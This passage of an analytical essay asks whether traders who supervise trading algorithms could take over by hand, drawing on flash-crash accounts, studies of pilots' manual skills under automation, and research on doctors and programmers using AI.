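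In a crisis, volume might be ten times as high. Each trader would then make ten trades a minute, which would take 50 seconds and leave 10 for repricing. Getting through the list would take two hours, so the average quote would be an hour old. If a share has fallen from $50 to $49 since the trader last repriced it, faster firms will sell to the desk at the old price, and the desk will lose about a dollar on every share it buys.

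More practice would not keep this desk's quotes current. Even if the traders could reprice a share in 6 seconds, the average quote in the busy market would still be half an hour old.

But the traders would not have to keep quoting all 400 shares. If each quoted only five, the average quote would be about half a minute old, even at ten times the normal volume. That is far slower than an algorithm, but might be good enough with a wide spread.

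Practised human market makers did something similar on the New York Stock Exchange. Corwin and Coughenour (2008), in *Limited Attention and the Allocation of Effort in Securities Trading*, studied the exchange's specialists, as its designated market makers were then called. When activity increased, the specialists concentrated on their most active stocks, and their other stocks became more expensive to trade. They were short of attention rather than practice, since they quoted prices for a living.

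Traders who work by hand can also take too long to find out what they have traded. In a reminiscence published by S&P Global, a technology supplier describes a desk that could spot within seconds when index futures were mispriced against the underlying shares. The desk traded the shares by hand and needed about 30 minutes to find out what it had actually bought or sold, so it often missed the chance to close its positions.

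Speed and scale are therefore strong reasons to doubt that a trader could take over by hand from a program that quotes hundreds of stocks. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a trader could quote a handful, and they hardly apply when a trader has one large position to sell.

### Getting out is also trading

An anti-trader still has to wind down the position, and in a falling market this may be the hardest trade of the year. Suppose the desk owns 300,000 shares that were worth $50 each when the program failed. Selling them all within a few minutes might push the average price down to $49.50, which would cost the desk $150,000. Selling over an hour might push the average price down by only 10 cents, which would cost $30,000. But if the market also falls steadily by $2 during that hour, the desk gets about $1 less per share on average and loses a further $300,000. The trader has to guess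 whether the fall will continue, and market feel is supposed to help with that judgement.

An automatic exit avoids this problem only if the program still works and selling is right. Interviewee 8 told Beunza and colleagues that if a price dropped without any news, he would normally assume that somebody had made a typing mistake and that the price would bounce back. A model that sold after a three per cent fall would sell near the bottom if he was right, but would get out in time, while he was still waiting, if he was wrong.

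Supervisors who only have to leave the market still need some trading skill, but less of it. They need to be able to hedge and sell, but not to quote buy and sell prices continuously. Firms that always carry small positions need even less skill, because selling at bad prices loses them little.

### When everybody leaves

Other firms can usually absorb the business of one that leaves the market. But if many leave at once, there may be hardly anyone left to trade with, and each firm's exit becomes more expensive.

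The best account of why firms leave the market comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when futures on the main American share index fell 5% in five minutes and then recovered. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech, describes long interviews that staff at the SEC, America's markets regulator, held with the firms involved. Some market makers switched to trading by hand that afternoon, but many firms cut back or stopped because they had hit their risk limits or were not sure whether the prices on their systems were real. They could not trade on wrong prices, and did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were right.

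That was prudent for each firm, but the effect on some shares was absurd. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman was struck that there wasn't $25 million available in the entire market to buy the shares at the 23% discount.

Rules for individual firms do not solve this problem and may add to it. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* points out that regulators often assume one firm's errors cause the instability, so they require every firm to be able to pause its trading immediately. But liquidity also benefits people who are not party to a trade. Dolgopolov (2016) discusses this as one of the reasons for regulating market makers in *Regulating Merchants of Liquidity*.

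Firms may also influence one another. If traders ring their friends to ask who is still in the market, as Interviewee 8 did, one withdrawal could easily lead to the next. Beunza and colleagues speculated that people who had worked together for years might react to a crisis in similar ways. AI could have a similar effect. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund has warned that adopting it could lead to herd behaviour and flash crashes, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026).

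One answer to this objection is that the damage may be brief. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* points out that markets have recovered from flash crashes within minutes, because people realised that algorithms had malfunctioned and that the economy had not suddenly got worse. A quick recovery doesn't help someone who sold at the bottom, but it is a reason not to treat every withdrawal as a disaster.

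Fast firms do not always leave the market in a crisis, either. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) estimates that the trading such firms did by offering prices for others to accept rose by about 13% between the months before the pandemic and the peak of the crisis in 2020. Trading still became much more expensive, as spreads roughly tripled in March.

People who can trade by hand also withdraw from the market in a crisis. In the crash of October 1987, human market makers backed off, and some may not have answered their phones, according to WatersTechnology's *Auto-Ex Systems Hold Up Under Heavy Volume*. They presumably had all the skill that supervisors are now said to have lost. Mass withdrawal does harm, so there is good reason to want somebody to stay, but keeping supervisors in practice would not guarantee that they stayed.

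Exchanges can instead make everyone stop trading at the same time. In the flash crash, each firm had its own rules for pausing, so firms paused at different times. Berman compared this to a stadium in which half the people stand and half sit, so that many cannot see. After the crash, American exchanges began to halt trading in a share that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. A five-minute halt would help people who have to trade by hand, because each trader in the illustration above could reprice 25 shares in that time.

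### Which firms can leave

A high-frequency firm that trades its own money can leave the market most easily. *Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines second-by-second trading in the index futures that fell in May 2010, a market where nobody had a formal duty to quote. Firms that normally stood between buyers and sellers did not take on risky positions that were large relative to the selling. Their supervisors mainly needed to stop the program, check the position and close what was probably a modest holding. Losing the ability to trade by hand would do such a firm little harm, except perhaps that it would miss the chance to profit while others were panicking.

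A bank dealer has clients, and a client who can't get a price in a crisis may take the business elsewhere. The dealer may also hold options, which still need hedging after the bank stops quoting. Hand-trading skill is therefore worth more at a bank, though clients may want to phone less often than dealers think. October 2018 was a volatile month for US government bonds, although markets have had far more volatile ones. Trading on electronic order books was nearly 35% higher than in September, while trading by voice and instant message fell by nearly 13%, according to Greenwich Associates (2018).

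A broker that executes orders for clients may have no position of its own. If its algorithm fails halfway through selling 480,000 shares, the broker can stop, but the client still owns 240,000 shares in a falling market. Somebody has to call the client and decide how to continue. The broker's supervisor needs to judge how fast to sell, and hardly needs to know how to quote prices.

Pace mattered in the large order that helped set off the flash crash, when a fund used an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Kirilenko and colleagues recount that the algorithm aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and if 100,000 traded, it would try to sell 9,000. A supervisor with a feel for the market might have noticed that the extra volume did not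 mean there were more real buyers. Slowing the algorithm down would have required that judgement but no trading by hand.

The obligation to keep quoting may demand little of market makers in practice, even though it should give them the greatest need for people who can quote by hand. During the flash crash, some firms met their obligations with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at a penny, that they never expected anyone to accept. The SEC banned these in November 2010 and required quotes within a reasonable range of the market price, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*.

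Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied market makers under contract with the Paris exchange. The firms had to quote buying and selling prices at least 95% of the time. They could therefore stop quoting for about 25 minutes of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, while the sudden falls in the study typically lasted 9.5 minutes. The contracts offered no extra reward for staying during a crisis. A firm that bought €1 million of shares by having its quote accepted could earn a rebate of about €22 instead of paying the standard fee of €55. If it bought at the start of an average fall, it would be down about €13,500 at the bottom.

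The researchers found 148 such falls in 37 large French stocks in 2013, none big enough to trigger the exchange's safeguards. When a single stock fell, the market makers generally bought, and those at investment banks did so more consistently than those at specialist high-frequency firms. But on the two days when 13 or 14 stocks fell together, both groups joined in the selling, and slower traders bought from them. Two days is a small sample, and the slower traders were simply those the regulator did not class as high-frequency, so many of them may have used algorithms too. Still, the buyers on those days were people or programs that could take their time, while the firms with a duty to quote were selling.

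## What happens to pilots' manual skills under automation

Airline pilots have taken tests of their manual flying skills, but traders who supervise algorithms have not been tested on trading by hand. Pilots first learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automatic systems. Researchers can switch those systems off in a simulator and see how much of the skill is left.

What studies find depends partly on whether they test hand-eye skill, such as steering by the instruments, or cognitive skill, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly a simulator on instruments, one with twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months. The participants had forgotten a good deal of the procedures. Their control of the aircraft had slipped on some measures, but never by enough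 to matter in practice.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether the same pattern holds for pilots who keep flying but leave most of the work to automation. These pilots can occasionally switch the automation off to practise, and they should be checking its work constantly. Their cognitive skills might survive if they check it properly, but might fade if they "set it and forget it", even while their control of the aircraft remains good.

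### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for American carriers and averaged about 17,800 hours of flying experience. On a normal flight, an autopilot moves the controls, an autothrottle sets the engine power, a flight director shows which way to steer, and a flight management computer works out the route and follows it. Casner and colleagues took these aids away in different combinations while the pilots flew into Memphis, which most of them did not know. A second pilot, who was working for the researchers, carried out instructions but offered no advice.

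The pilots' control was mostly intact. With neither the autopilot nor the flight director, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots during the arrival, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final approach, they made three serious deviations, one to the side and two up or down. They noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The article is inconsistent about the flight director's effect. In the table, the pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, but according to the text, they did worse with it. The text also gives an odds ratio of 9, which matches the table's counts (12/20 divided by 2/30) but would be the same if the columns had been swapped. The table is probably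 right, because the flight director makes the job easier and because Casner and colleagues went on to recommend more practice without it. If so, the pilots controlled the aircraft well until they got busy.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which all of them had learned to do and none still practised. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Four did not set the course for the final approach and ended up at least two nautical miles off to one side. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three had gone below the lowest altitude the chart allowed.

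The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of it. These are the numbers of pilots, out of 16:

| What failed | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
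| Every airspeed reading | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

In a stall, the wings stop producing enough lift to hold the aircraft up. The last row is odd because 15 pilots worked out that the airspeed was wrong, yet 15 set off the stall warning. Some may have worked it out only after several warnings. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots had at most 2 warnings, and the other half had 4 to 13.

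Seven of the 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Wandering thoughts

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots lose cognitive skill when they stop following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't.

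Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and set off the stall warning more often (a correlation of .76). Mind-wandering was therefore associated with about 31% (.56 squared) of the variation between pilots in navigation errors and 58% (.76 squared) of the variation in stall warnings. But with only 16 pilots, these estimates are imprecise. The true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8.

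Wandering thoughts showed no such relation to errors of control. Casner told Inside Science that building a mental picture of the flight and keeping it up to date was "flat-out intellectual work", and that failures in this work were the ones that worried the team.

The researchers measured attention and performance in the same few hours, so they could not tell what caused the correlations. Years of inattention may have worn the skill away, or some of the pilots may have been less able, or less interested that day, and therefore both daydreamed and made mistakes.

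Nobody tested these pilots earlier in their careers, either. They had all once learned to navigate by beacon and were presumably better at it then, but nobody knows by how much. The comparison between the two kinds of skill is also not quite fair, because eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, whereas none practised with beacons. Their cognitive skill might have held up better with as much practice.

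Casner and colleagues cautioned that the pilots had mastered instrument scanning and control before they began to rely on automation. If airlines cut back on that early training, later pilots may not retain these skills as well.

### Pilots whose control had faded

Other researchers have found that control fades too. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots a harder task, an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The pilots followed the radio beams of the instrument landing system down through cloud, did not see the runway in time, and had to climb away.

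Examiners judged 22% of the pilots tolerable but notably weaker than the others. None of them had failed the licence check just before the experiment, so their skills were still within the range an airline accepts.

The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the previous month, and some had flown none. Those who had flown more kept their speed steadier. After Ebbatson allowed for total flying hours, the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in speed was −.44 among the 46 pilots in that analysis, so recent practice was associated with about a fifth of the differences in speed control. He tested dozens of measures, and a few would have looked significant by chance, but twelve were significant. On all twelve, the pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately or moved the controls more gently.

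Total flying hours made no detectable difference. Even pilots who had spent much of their careers on older aircraft with little automation were no better at holding the flight path or speed, though they handled the controls somewhat more smoothly. This is evidence against the idea that veterans can rely on skills they learned early in their careers.

But pilots partly choose how often to switch the autopilot off, and good ones may choose to do it more. Many told Ebbatson that hand flying was a "catch 22" because they might stray outside the limits if they did it and would lose the skill if they didn't. A better test would randomly assign people to work by hand or with an automated aid, as Volz (2018) set out to do for flight planning in *Cognitive skill degradation*.

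Airline schedules provide a rough substitute for random assignment, because pilots on short routes land far more often than pilots on long routes. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared 126 randomly chosen pilots from one European airline. The short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month and the long-haul pilots two or three. All of them flew an approach by hand without a flight director. Route length predicted precision better than any other factor, including total experience and time since flight school. The short-haul captains had left flight school an average of 18 years earlier, and the long-haul first officers 12, so time since training is unlikely to explain why the short-haul pilots flew more precisely.

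In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) went back to the same flights to see how the pilots had used the controls. The pilot's display marks distance from the beam that gives horizontal guidance in "dots", and pilots must stay within one dot to meet the licensing standard. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where the approach is most demanding, the short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 of a dot off the beam. The long-haul pilots were about twice as far off, at 0.24 to 0.28, but on average still well inside the limit.

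They were also more likely to leave a small sideways deviation uncorrected, perhaps to save effort because hand flying was harder work for them. Yet they moved the stick more, and more often in two directions at once, which the title calls stirring the pot. This looks rather like the overcorrection Bainbridge expected from out-of-practice operators.

Averages can hide poor individual flights. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), apparently an earlier part of the same research, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went beyond one dot at some point, which would have failed them in a licence test. The gap in overall accuracy was very large, with effect sizes of up to .79 on the same scale as a correlation. But Haslbeck and colleagues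 deliberately picked the two groups likely to differ most, and leaving out everyone in between makes an effect look bigger. The first officers' latest simulator sessions had also included hand flying, while the captains' had been more about making decisions.

A harder problem for all three comparisons is that the long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340 simulator and the short-haul pilots flew an A320 simulator. The A340 is over four times as heavy, and although Airbus designed the two to handle alike, they may not be equally easy to fly by hand. It would have helped to test some long-haul pilots in an A320 simulator after giving them time to get used to it.

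In a study without a comparison group, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate, although they had rated their own skills highly. By contrast, 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their skills worse.

### Why the studies disagree about control

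Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured deviations. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only if the needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot who was twice as far off the beam as a practised colleague, but still within one dot, would have made no error by that standard. The German researchers measured how far off each pilot was, however slightly. So control may get measurably worse without practice, even if experienced pilots seldom lose enough of it to get into trouble. The difference in measurement doesn't fully account for the seven captains who went outside the licensing limit.

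Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots, so they could have found no significant difference even if skills had declined moderately. Their pilots were also volunteers. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues avoided volunteers as far as they could because they thought skilled pilots were more likely to come forward.

The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. Ebbatson's pilots had lost an engine, and the pilots in the 747 simulator controlled their speed worst while abandoning a landing. Ebbatson suggests that experts use a mental model of the aircraft to predict how it will respond. A pilot who is out of practice has a poorer model, so flying takes more attention and the pilot neglects something, often the speed.

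If he is right, hand-eye and cognitive skills are less distinct than the 1971 experiment suggested. Holding a steady speed on an approach requires moving the throttles accurately and knowing several seconds ahead that the aircraft is about to slow down. A pilot might keep the first ability and lose some of the second, but a record of speed alone would not show which had declined.

### How fast skills fade

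Experiments outside the cockpit also show that hand-eye skill declines with time. A review of research on skill retention (MITRE, 2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a two-dimensional tracking task for either one hour or eight. The researchers retested them after gaps of one day to two years. The longer the gap, the less time the students stayed on target. After two years, those who had practised for eight hours did no better than those who had practised for one.

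Mengelkoch and his colleagues found that control held up well over four months, which seems to contradict this, but four months is much shorter than two years. The students also had only eight hours of practice, far less than an airline pilot has had, and may never have learned the task well enough to retain it.

People can also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In an earlier experiment with 538 students, those with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to get back to their former level. This helps people who can practise before they need the skill, but a pilot whose autopilot has just failed has no chance to practise first.

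More recently, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) examined which cognitive skills fade first. The study, funded by America's aviation regulator, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Each flew seven scenarios in a simulator of an aircraft they knew. Factual knowledge of how the automatic systems work and affect one another seemed to fade more than other kinds of knowledge. The pilots' ability to collect and combine information and make estimates suffered more than their ability to predict, plan and communicate.

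The pilots who had been away longest collected and combined information and made estimates slightly less often than the others. Lubold and colleagues thought time away was not the only cause. Each group had only eight people, so one or two weak pilots could account for the difference. The study also covered pilots who had stopped flying altogether, so its results apply more to returning from a long break than to years of supervising an autopilot. Still, they suggest that "cognitive skill" covers several abilities that do not all decline at the same rate.

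It would be convenient to have one number for how fast a pilot's skill fades. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to supply one with the formula

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill at the last practice, R(t) is the skill left after time t, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that cognitive skill falls by about 30% in four months, which makes λ about 0.09 a month. He also sets a minimum of 80% of the original skill. A pilot would drop below that after about two and a half months without practice.

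The arithmetic is correct, but the 30% figure has no apparent basis. Leonidov attributes it to Casner and colleagues, who did not report that figure or study a four-month break. Under the formula, skill also falls by the same proportion every month until almost none is left. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that pilots who rarely fly without a flight director can still do so fairly well.

Evidence from real flights might eventually give a better answer. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes an analysis of one operator outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on an approach. The landings were not necessarily bad, and the figures do not show whether these pilots had once flown better, so "crisis" is a strong word for this evidence.

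### Air France 447

The simulated failure that brought 15 pilots close to a stall resembles one on Air France flight 447 in 2009. An airspeed sensor gave faulty readings over the Atlantic, and shortly afterwards the automatic flight system disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. The one at the controls mostly held the nose up when he needed to lower it, and everyone on board died. In the simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first warning.

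The crash shows how badly a takeover can go when people misunderstand what is happening, but it is much weaker evidence that automation had eroded a skill the pilots once had. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, an article about ships, cites it as a case of skill degradation. But the article also quotes the official accident report, which listed the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause. Pilots who had never learned this skill could not have lost it through automation. Nobody knows how the same crew would have coped with the same fault ten years earlier, or in daylight with working instruments.

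Looking at more accidents helps only a little. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control of an aircraft, and in 41 of them the reports mentioned poor hand flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong use of the controls. That is a good reason to take hand flying seriously, but the category doesn't separate hand-eye errors from cognitive ones, or skills that pilots had lost from skills they had never learned. His figures also leave out crews that took over smoothly from a failed autopilot.

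## How far the findings on pilots apply to traders

The studies of pilots apply to traders only if the two jobs need similar skills and whatever makes pilots keep or lose those skills also exists on a trading desk, and both conditions are partly met.

### Matching the skills

Entering an order is the closest a trader comes to steering an aircraft. The trader chooses the instrument, types the price and quantity, checks them and presses the key, and after doing this thousands of times hardly has to think about it. Deciding how much to sell at once takes more thought because the trader has to predict how the price will respond, much as a pilot has to anticipate the aircraft slowing down.

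Keeping track of positions and pending orders is the trader's version of navigation. Suppose a trader has to sell 60,000 shares by hand. The trader has sold 22,000 and has orders for another 8,000 waiting on two exchanges when a broker calls with a buyer for the remaining 38,000. If the trader agrees and forgets to cancel the waiting orders, the desk may sell 8,000 shares it does not own. Each step is easy, but the trader has to remember what comes next. The pilots who read an altitude aloud and then did not descend to it made the same kind of mistake.

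For a trader, the equivalent of a failed instrument is bad data or a faulty price. The trader's screen might show a share at $50 while another data service shows $47. Casner and colleagues gave pilots a similar problem by making one altimeter lag while the others worked. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. So did seven of the eleven who did check, perhaps because they looked too late. The pilots who strayed followed the faulty altimeter and disregarded the flight director. A trader could just as easily keep trusting the usual screen.

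If traders are like pilots, years without practice should affect their skills roughly as follows. These are inferences from the pilot studies, not findings about traders.

| Trading skill | Nearest piloting skill | Likely state after years without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Entering an order | Steering by the instruments | Slower and clumsier, but seldom badly wrong |
| Choosing the size and pace of orders | Controlling speed while busy | Noticeably worse under pressure |
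| Tracking positions and pending orders | Navigating by radio beacon | Frequent and sometimes serious mistakes |
| Spotting and explaining a wrong price | Handling a failed instrument | Quick to see that something is wrong, slower to work out what |

Supervisors will probably lose the skill of tracking positions and pending orders first, because the system does it for them on every ordinary day. Their ability to spot a wrong price may hold up better than the comparable skill did among the pilots. Seyfert's traders looked into odd prices as part of their job, whereas most of the pilots rarely or never practised with puzzling instruments. Three of the 16 pilots did not report much training in this to begin with, so some of the pilots' trouble may have come from never having learned the skill.

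### What goes wrong on a trading floor

There is some evidence about which mistakes traders make, but not about whether lack of practice causes them. *Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016) analysed about 750 incidents that staff at a large energy trading firm reported over two years, or roughly 1% of its trades. In 70% of the incidents, the firm's controls caught the error in time.

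The most common problem, present in 61% of incidents, was a slip or a lapse of memory, such as typing an extra zero. If nothing else went wrong, these usually did little harm because somebody noticed them. Poor situation awareness, which means failing to notice or understand what is happening or to anticipate what comes next, played a part in 51% of incidents, and poor teamwork in 40%. Errors that got past the controls most often involved both poor situation awareness and poor teamwork. In one incident, a trader misread the system and hedged a position that was flat, so the hedge was itself a new bet.

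This fits the pilot studies fairly well, since manual mistakes were less dangerous than mistakes about the situation. But typing mistakes may have been harmless mainly because the firm was good at catching them. When a trader takes over from the algorithm, some of the automatic checks may have failed along with it, and an extra zero in an order could then be very expensive.

The reports were also voluntary, and Leaver and Reader suspected that people would rather admit a typing mistake than a bad decision, which may be why they found decision-making problems in fewer than 4% of incidents. The firm made about 37,500 trades a year, or 150 per working day, so its staff were not supervising programs that trade thousands of times an hour.

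About 90% of the incidents involved more than one team, which suggests that the pilot experiments may overstate the risk for traders. The second pilot in the 747 simulator was told not to offer advice, whereas traders usually have colleagues who can speak up. *Near misses in financial trading* (Reader, 2018) examined 1,000 errors that a trading firm caught in time, and found that teamwork helped to prevent harm in 65% of them and situation awareness in 46%. If a supervisor loses track of a pending order, a colleague nearby may still be following it.

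Neither study compared traders who were in practice with traders who were not, or had anyone take over from an algorithm. Nobody had to take over from a program in Cartlidge's laboratory market, either. There is little other research. Leaver's thesis, also called *Human factors in financial trading*, includes a systematic review of how attention, teamwork and similar skills matter in trading, which covers just 19 studies.

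### Differences between a cockpit and a desk

The most obvious difference is that a trader can often stop trading, while a pilot has to land. The pilot results therefore overstate the problem for traders, at least at firms that carry small positions. But a pilot's closest equivalent to leaving the market is abandoning a landing, which still requires flying, and that was when the pilots in the 747 simulator had the most trouble with their speed.

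Traders, however, have probably kept less of their skill than pilots with the same amount of automation, because pilots face stricter training and testing requirements. Under the American rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot who has not flown for six months may no longer fly on instruments, although one who flies by sight and carries no passengers can wait almost two years. The pilots in their experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, and airlines and regulators had checked them throughout their careers, often in simulators. RTS 6 does not require anything similar for trading by hand.

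An aircraft changes little while its pilot is out of practice. A 747 responds to the controls as it did ten years ago, so a pilot who remembers how to fly it still knows how to fly it. A trader may correctly remember that the market in some share could absorb 2,000 shares a minute, when it can now absorb only 1,000. This difference also makes the pilot results too optimistic for traders, at least for a veteran who has stopped following prices. A supervisor who watches the market every day should notice some of the change.

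Unlike the air a pilot flies through, other traders also react to what they think a trader intends. Buyers may lower their bids if they guess that a desk has to sell. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) describe how traders on an exchange floor work out one another's motives. They treat an order called out in a fearful voice differently from a confident one, and they worry that a person who accepts their price knows something they do not. No test of pilots covers this skill, so how fast it fades is unknown.

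Even a trader who still had the skill might have less information to work with. Beunza and Millo cite research by Zaloom, who found that handheld devices on the trading floor removed the information that brokers used to get from each other's voices. But they also cite Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, who found that people could negotiate as effectively through a screen as over the telephone. A veteran voice trader who has to take over at a keyboard may therefore be at a disadvantage, but perhaps not a big one.

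Traders also do different work from pilots between emergencies, so the findings on pilots may overstate the problem for traders. Pilots whose minds wandered more did worse at navigation, and a long flight on autopilot leaves plenty of time for daydreaming. Many traders who supervise algorithms are busier, which may keep them up to date on the market. That would not apply to someone who watches a quiet program overnight.

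Some traders have a routine like a pilot's. When the New York Stock Exchange automated, it kept its trading floor and reserved manual trading for the opening, the close and crises. Beunza and Millo studied how this arrangement developed between 2003 and 2012. A floor trader who handles the open and the close by hand gets regular practice, as a short-haul pilot does by landing several times a week. Most supervisors have no set time each day for trading by hand. They are more like the pilots who had learned to navigate by beacon but no longer did it.

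The most important difference is that many supervisors never learned to trade by hand. Pilots mostly keep their control of the aircraft, but this depends on their having mastered it first. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots said they had had considerable training and practice in flying without an autopilot or flight director. None of the pilot experiments tested anyone who had learned to fly by watching the autopilot, who would be more like a recruit who has only ever supervised. Research on people who work at screens with AI can help fill this gap. Some studies look at experienced doctors, who are more like veteran traders, and others look at people learning to program, who are more like recruits.

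### Experienced doctors who use AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

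That is a fall of about a fifth in a very short time, and unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). But nobody assigned patients at random. If the doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have been less likely to have them. Seasonal differences or a longer trend could also have contributed.

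A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
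|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had it. They also seemed to find more afterwards than they had before using it, but that difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

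They suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the examinations that the study measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore fade once people have to work without AI. That would help a doctor who stops using AI permanently more than a trader, who relies on the program until the minute it fails. In this respect, a trader who has to take over is more like the Polish doctors.

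The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The data for the experienced doctors are consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The AI also did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, possibly because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention. If they ignored it, they had no reason to lose their skill. Traders who supervise an algorithm can't ignore it in the same way, because it does the trading.

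In both countries, the doctors still steered the instrument and looked at the picture themselves, while the AI only pointed things out. A trading program takes over far more of the work, so if skills do fade with disuse, traders who supervise one should lose more skill than these doctors did.

### People who learn with AI

The evidence on learners is better, because researchers can decide at random who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

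The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, or working out why code fails, which is the part of the quiz most like taking over from a failed algorithm. Shen and Tamkin attribute this gap to the people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them themselves.

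How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But the groups were tiny, participants chose their own methods, and the more capable programmers may have preferred to do the work themselves.

Measuring how much people forget requires a second test some time after the task. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students immediately after a programming task and again two days later. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than students who could only search the web (89% against 69%), but remembered less about it in the first test (41% against 53%). In the second test, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the students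 with ChatGPT had learned less in the first place. If trading recruits are similar, refresher training alone won't be enough, because they will have learned too little to begin with.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that looks quite like a takeover from automation. One group built a program with unrestricted use of AI, and the other with more structured help. The groups were equally productive, but when they later had to maintain the code without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with a still high 39% of the other group.

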